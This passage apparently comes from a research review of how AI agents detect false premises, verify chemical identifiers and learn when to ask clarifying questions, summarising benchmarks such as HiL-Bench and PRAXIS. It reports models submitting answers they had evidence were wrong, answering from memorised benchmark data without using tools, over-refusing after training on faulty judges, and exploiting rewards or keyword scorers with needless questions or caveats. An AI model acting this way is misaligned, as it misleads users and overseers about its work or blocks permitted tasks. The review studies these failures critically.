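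But varied characters aren't necessarily realistic. The agronomist in *PersonaScienceBench* is over 85, lives in rural Eastern Europe, speaks only Mandarin and has no formal education. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles can contain contradictions and don't represent real groups of researchers.

Song and colleagues tried harder than most to make their simulated user lifelike. They took its writing styles from a large collection of real chatbot conversations and matched how often real users gave different kinds of feedback. Three people then rated 74 of its messages for naturalness, giving an average of 4.55 out of 5. These ratings suggest that the wording is realistic, but they don't show whether the simulated user leaves out as much as people do. A natural-sounding reply can still include a fact that a real person would have forgotten to mention.

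## What makes agents better at noticing and asking

If an agent never opens the record for CHEMBL5, a program that compares the compound name in the request with the ID would help. If it opens the record, sees that it describes a different compound, nalidixic acid, and carries on, its instructions may have given it no reason to mention the conflict. An agent that mentions its doubts but never stops for an answer may need training in when to ask. Each remedy can cause new errors, usually false alarms or needless questions, and few studies of the remedies measured them.

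### Checking identifiers in code

Ordinary code can look up identifiers so that an agent doesn't have to rely on the model's memory, which is unreliable for compounds even in large models. In *PRAXIS*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write structured records of biology cases without database access. Their program then looked up the identifiers in ChEMBL, PubChem, UniProt and other sources, and found errors in 13 of the 30 drug records and three of the ten on cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging frozen molecules. It found no errors in the ten records each on proteins, gene editing and omics (large-scale measurements such as gene activity).

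| Error in the drug record | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong ChEMBL ID or wrong tautomer | 6 |
| Different stereochemistry | 4 |
| Invalid DOI (the identifier of a publication) | 2 |
| ChEMBL ID that doesn't exist | 1 |

A program that checked only whether each identifier exists would have caught the last three errors and probably missed the other ten. Finding those ten required comparing the compound in the database with the one in the record.

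To repair the errors, the program searched ChEMBL by drug name and compared names, IDs, SMILES strings and connectivity (which atoms bond to which). Ma and colleagues count all 13 errors as automatically repaired, 12 with a new structure and one with a new ID. These counts are a little puzzling, since a new chemical structure can't fix an invalid DOI. In a spot check, 12 of the repairs were acceptable, and the other went to a person because the boundary between two tautomers was unclear. Overall, 29 of the 30 drug records (96.7%) either passed the check or were repaired.

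Searching by name worked because the errors were the model's own, and the program could assume the drug's name was correct. In a user's request, the name itself could be wrong. Given "aspirin (CHEMBL5)", the same method would substitute CHEMBL25, which would be a silent repair unless the agent reported the change.

### An identity check for a name and an ID

An agent can use the same lookups without assuming that the name is right:

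1. Look up the name and keep every compound that matches, not just the first.
2. Look up the ID exactly as the user typed it. If it has no record, belongs to something other than a compound, or has been split into several entries, treat that as a conflict.
3. Decide which structural details matter for the task.
4. Remove the other details from both structures and compare what remains.
5. If the structures match, continue. If they don't, use any other evidence of what the user meant. When a wrong guess would be cheap and reversible, proceed with the likelier compound and flag the conflict. Otherwise, ask, and name both compounds in the question.

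The next table applies the procedure to four requests.

| Request | Result of the comparison | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Binding data for aspirin, with the ID of nalidixic acid | Different molecules at any level | Return aspirin's data and flag the ID, or ask before a long analysis |
| Binding data for nalidixic acid, with the ID of its sodium salt | Same drug once the program ignores sodium and charge | Continue |
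| Weight of one millimole of nalidixic acid, with the ID of its sodium salt | Different substances (about 232 mg for the acid, 254 mg for the salt) | Ask which form the user has |
| Binding data for escitalopram, with the ID of citalopram | Same atoms and bonds, different stereochemistry | Flag or ask, depending on the cost |

The agent should treat stereochemistry as unknown if a record leaves it out. Checking a compound's name against its ID can't catch the mistake when a user copies both from the wrong compound, because the two agree. El Agente Gráfico's check on crystal structures worked on the same principle. It caught two swaps but also blocked a valid file.

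### Remembering earlier failures

A request can name the right compound but specify the wrong method. To catch such cases, Ma and colleagues gave their agents a memory of 278 worked cases, 110 recorded failures, 156 rules and 150 step-by-step workflows. The agents retrieve relevant entries before planning. On 55 new tasks, the share of answers with a scientifically unsafe recommendation fell from 58.2% without the memory to 21.8% with the full memory.

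One task involved screening compounds against EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. Without the memory, the agent relied on a single docking program (software that estimates how well a molecule fits a protein) and ignored the difference between normal EGFR and a drug-resistant mutant. With the memory, the agent asked for a second program and warned that results for the normal protein couldn't substitute for results for the mutant.

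The recorded failures probably contributed, since the unsafe rate fell from 54.5% to 36.4% when they were added to the successful cases, though the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). The scoring used keywords and other fixed text patterns, so it may have missed unsafe advice that was worded unexpectedly.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an overcautious memory could discourage valid research, but their tests provide little evidence about this risk. In one gene-editing test, a rule in the system required laboratory validation for all four guide molecules and received full marks, but a rule that always required validation would have received the same score.

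### Splitting the work between a planner and an executor

An agent can also miss a problem because it starts work before considering what the task requires. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* tested whether splitting the work between two models helps, using 1,036 tasks made impossible by removing tools. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies what each step needs, and an executor then calls the tools. In the single-agent tests, models were prompted to judge first whether the task was feasible, and to reply with "STOP" and a reason if it wasn't.

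| System | Impossible tasks wrongly continued |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B alone | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 plans, GPT-OSS-120B executes | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B plans, GPT-5.5 executes | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B plans, GPT-OSS-120B executes | 2.6% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the nine single models. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor, which makes sense if listing the necessary tools exposes the missing one. Oddly, though, Qwen3.5-122B did so well as a planner after doing so poorly alone. It may have stopped more readily as a planner, whether or not the task was possible.

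The study can't rule this out because it ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. Each pair's combined score uses the executor's solo success rate on the original, sound tasks. A planner that stopped every time would have scored a perfect 0% in the table, so the results don't show whether achieving the 2.6% would also mean completing fewer sound tasks.

Continuing also didn't always lead to a wrong answer. For every model, the study's separate count of impossible tasks completed correctly equals the number wrongly continued (223 for GPT-5.5). The team checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools. It may have memorised the answers, since the original tasks were public.

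Letting a single model reason before acting reduced wrong continuation by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest workarounds when it should have stopped.

Planning would help less with the aspirin request, because no tool is missing. "Retrieve the measurements for CHEMBL5" is a feasible step, so the agent would notice the conflict only if its plan included comparing the ID with the name.

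### Prompting the agent to report hazards

Instructions can also make an agent more likely to tell the user what it finds, as the guided prompt in *SCICONVBENCH* did for some contradictions. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman tested a more general approach that doesn't require knowing the fault in advance. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, gives an agent raw data files to prepare for analysis. The files contain hazards such as inconsistent units and gaps in coverage.

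One task uses a file that lists all the companies in the S&P 500 stock index on a given date in a single cell. An agent that read only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that tracked one stock instead of the index. The benchmark scores the data and the warnings separately, so an agent can prepare the data correctly and still lose points for not mentioning a hazard.

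The remedy, PRVR (Plan-Run-Verify-Resolve), adds steps before and after the agent's usual work. A planning step lists the task's goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. After the agent finishes, a verification step checks the answer. If it finds a fault, the system tries again with corrections or asks a person to step in.

PRVR raised the share of hazards that Claude Haiku 4.5 reported from 0.738 to 0.898. The rate rose from 0.571 to 0.739 when the prompt gave no hint of the hazard, and from 0.759 to 0.934 when it gave one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, scored 0.852 without PRVR. Haiku was evidently able to report many of the hazards it had left out.

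The average task score, which also counts whether the data are right, rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 0.103 of this gain to the planning step and only 0.011 to the retries after verification. Another 0.087 came from reading the agent's answers more tolerantly. In 22 of 147 runs without PRVR, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the scorer rejected it. The more tolerant reading may also explain some of the rise in reported hazards, but that rate couldn't be recalculated from the archived runs.

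The hazard most like a false premise was documentation that described a different format from the one in the file. Without PRVR, Haiku reported it in none of 18 cases and Sonnet in one of 19, although both almost always reported problems with units. The published results don't show whether PRVR helped with this hazard in particular.

The results don't show how many false warnings PRVR caused. The scorer searches each answer for keywords, so an agent could score well by adding a standard list of caveats to every answer, leaving the user to work out which ones applied. PRVR also used about 36% more tokens per task and didn't improve the scores of two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

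### Tasks that an agent can't finish without asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, studied the decision to ask. The team, from the AI data company Scale AI, took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks and planted three to five blockers in each. A blocker is a gap or conflict that the agent can resolve only by asking. There are 1,131 in total:

- Missing information (42%), such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick".
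- Ambiguous requests (36%), such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently.
- Contradictory information (22%), such as a question about hydrocarbons that includes metals, although hydrocarbons contain only carbon and hydrogen.

Agents discover most of the blockers only after they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, its question recall fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

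The agent asks questions by calling a tool in which a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question is about one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The team kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so guessing rarely works.

When the four models in the main comparison had all the information from the start, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. The next table shows how models did when they had to ask for missing information. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

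| Model | Tasks solved | Question precision | Question recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |
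| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |

Agents can fail to ask for different reasons. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 8 of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. These models are no longer the newest.

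### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the behaviour that earned the most reward more likely. Ask-F1 is a poor reward by itself because it gives one score at the end and doesn't show which questions helped. The team replaced it with two simpler parts:

- Each question earns 0.3 if it targets a blocker, and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats one that the agent has already resolved.
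- At the end, the agent earns the share of the blockers that it asked about.

In a task with four blockers, an agent that asks one good question about each earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2. Six useless questions would reduce this to 1.6. Finding one more blocker is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so another question pays off on average if its chance p of finding one satisfies

0.55p > 0.1(1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 15%, so an agent that learned this reward perfectly would ask even when five questions in six were likely to be useless. That is too often for quick tasks. Increasing the penalty to 0.55 would raise the threshold to 50%.

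Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks, and tested each version on 30 other tasks from the same domain. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Each version also asked better questions in the domain it wasn't trained on, though these gains were smaller. This suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask. They plot the gains but don't state them in the text, and with 30 test tasks, one extra success raises the share solved by more than three percentage points.

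The results after training don't separate contradictions from missing information, so the gains may have come mostly from asking for missing details. Every task in the benchmark also has a blocker, so it doesn't test whether the trained model asks needless questions about sound requests.

### Training on false premises

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a model on false premises. They added confident but wrong claims to questions with known answers. In one physics question, the user wrongly asserts that the distance particles travel doesn't affect how many survive. The training questions came from mathematics and medicine, and the 400 test questions cover those fields plus general reasoning and graduate-level science (the GPQA set).

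The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on false premises and another on missing information. Both then took the false-premise test:

| Model | Corrected every false claim before answering | Correct final answer | Asked a redundant question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.8% | 44.3% | 0.8% |
| Trained on missing information | 64.1% | 62.8% | 21.0% |
| Trained on false premises | 89.4% | 54.8% | 46.3% |
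| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 74.9% | 84.0% | 2.5% |

Training on false premises greatly increased the number of corrections, but the model also asked a redundant question in nearly half the conversations. On a separate set of clear tasks, it answered directly only 50% of the time, compared with 100% before training. (All the scores on those tasks are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight of them.)

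The reward may explain the redundant questions. As published, it deducts 2.0 points for any answer before the last permitted turn, but only 0.8 for a question that addresses none of the faults. A model that has corrected every claim before the last turn therefore loses less by asking a pointless question than by answering.

Some of the GPQA answers may have leaked into the training, which would inflate the accuracy figures. On the original GPQA questions, with no false claims added, the training raised the 7B model's score from 30.9% to 78.1%. Better questioning can't easily explain that gain, because the model answered those questions in a single turn.

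### Rewards that discourage needless questions

Including complete problems in the training can help limit over-asking. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary number from half of their mathematics problems and left the rest complete. They rewarded the model for noticing the gap early and penalised it for requesting clarification on a complete problem. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B identified 90.8% of the incomplete problems, up from 4.6%, and solved complete problems at least as well as before.

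Much of this gain didn't require training. Telling the 1.5B model that information might be missing raised its detection rate to 45.7%. The same instruction raised a 3B model's rate from 28.0% to 81.5%, close to the 88.0% it reached with training. None of the problems contained a false statement, so the results don't show whether the method would help when a request contains a wrong ID.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward a question only if it improves the result. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help with the choice, while asking when the user must arrive does. During training, CLEAT pauses at a point in the conversation and tries both options several times, once with the question and once without. The value of the question is

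average result after asking − average result after proceeding

A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero. This resembles the earlier cost rule, except that the agent learns from outcomes instead of estimating the chance that its guess is wrong.

With Qwen3-4B, the CLEAT method raised accuracy on the false-premise questions from *When and What to Ask* from 57.2% to 61.3%. The best competing method reached 60.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. CLEAT helped more with vague requests, raising accuracy from 65.7% to 84.0% on a test of whether the agent asks about vague instructions and proceeds with complete ones. The method can choose only from a prepared list of possible questions and needs a simulated user that can replay the same moment many times.

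Most other training methods address missing or ambiguous information rather than false premises. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. The model asked good questions but rarely when trained with only the usefulness reward, and asked more often but less productively with only the timing reward. *SpeakRL* (2025) raised success in service conversations from 25.6% to 46.2%. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) adds the option of a conditional answer, such as "If the pressure is constant, the volume doubles", but it trains on logic problems and doesn't let the model obtain the missing fact. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) does train models to recognise false premises in questions, but its models process images as well as text.

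Little of this work tests scientific requests. *When and What to Ask* comes closest, with its science and medical questions, but its model has no tools, so it can't look anything up. HiL-Bench gives agents real databases, and a few of its questions concern chemistry or patients, but it doesn't report results for those questions separately. None of these teams tested a trained agent on a fault like the one in the aspirin request, where a scientific database would reveal the mistake.

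Several of these methods use another language model to judge answers, and training can also pass on the judge's mistakes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined models that had learned from such judges when to say "I don't know". The judges often rejected correct answers to questions about which country a place is in. A Llama model trained on their verdicts refused 83% of the country questions that it had reliably answered before, compared with 3% for one trained with an answer key. A judge that mistook a drug's salt for a different compound could similarly teach an agent to question every request that pairs the drug's name with the salt's ID.
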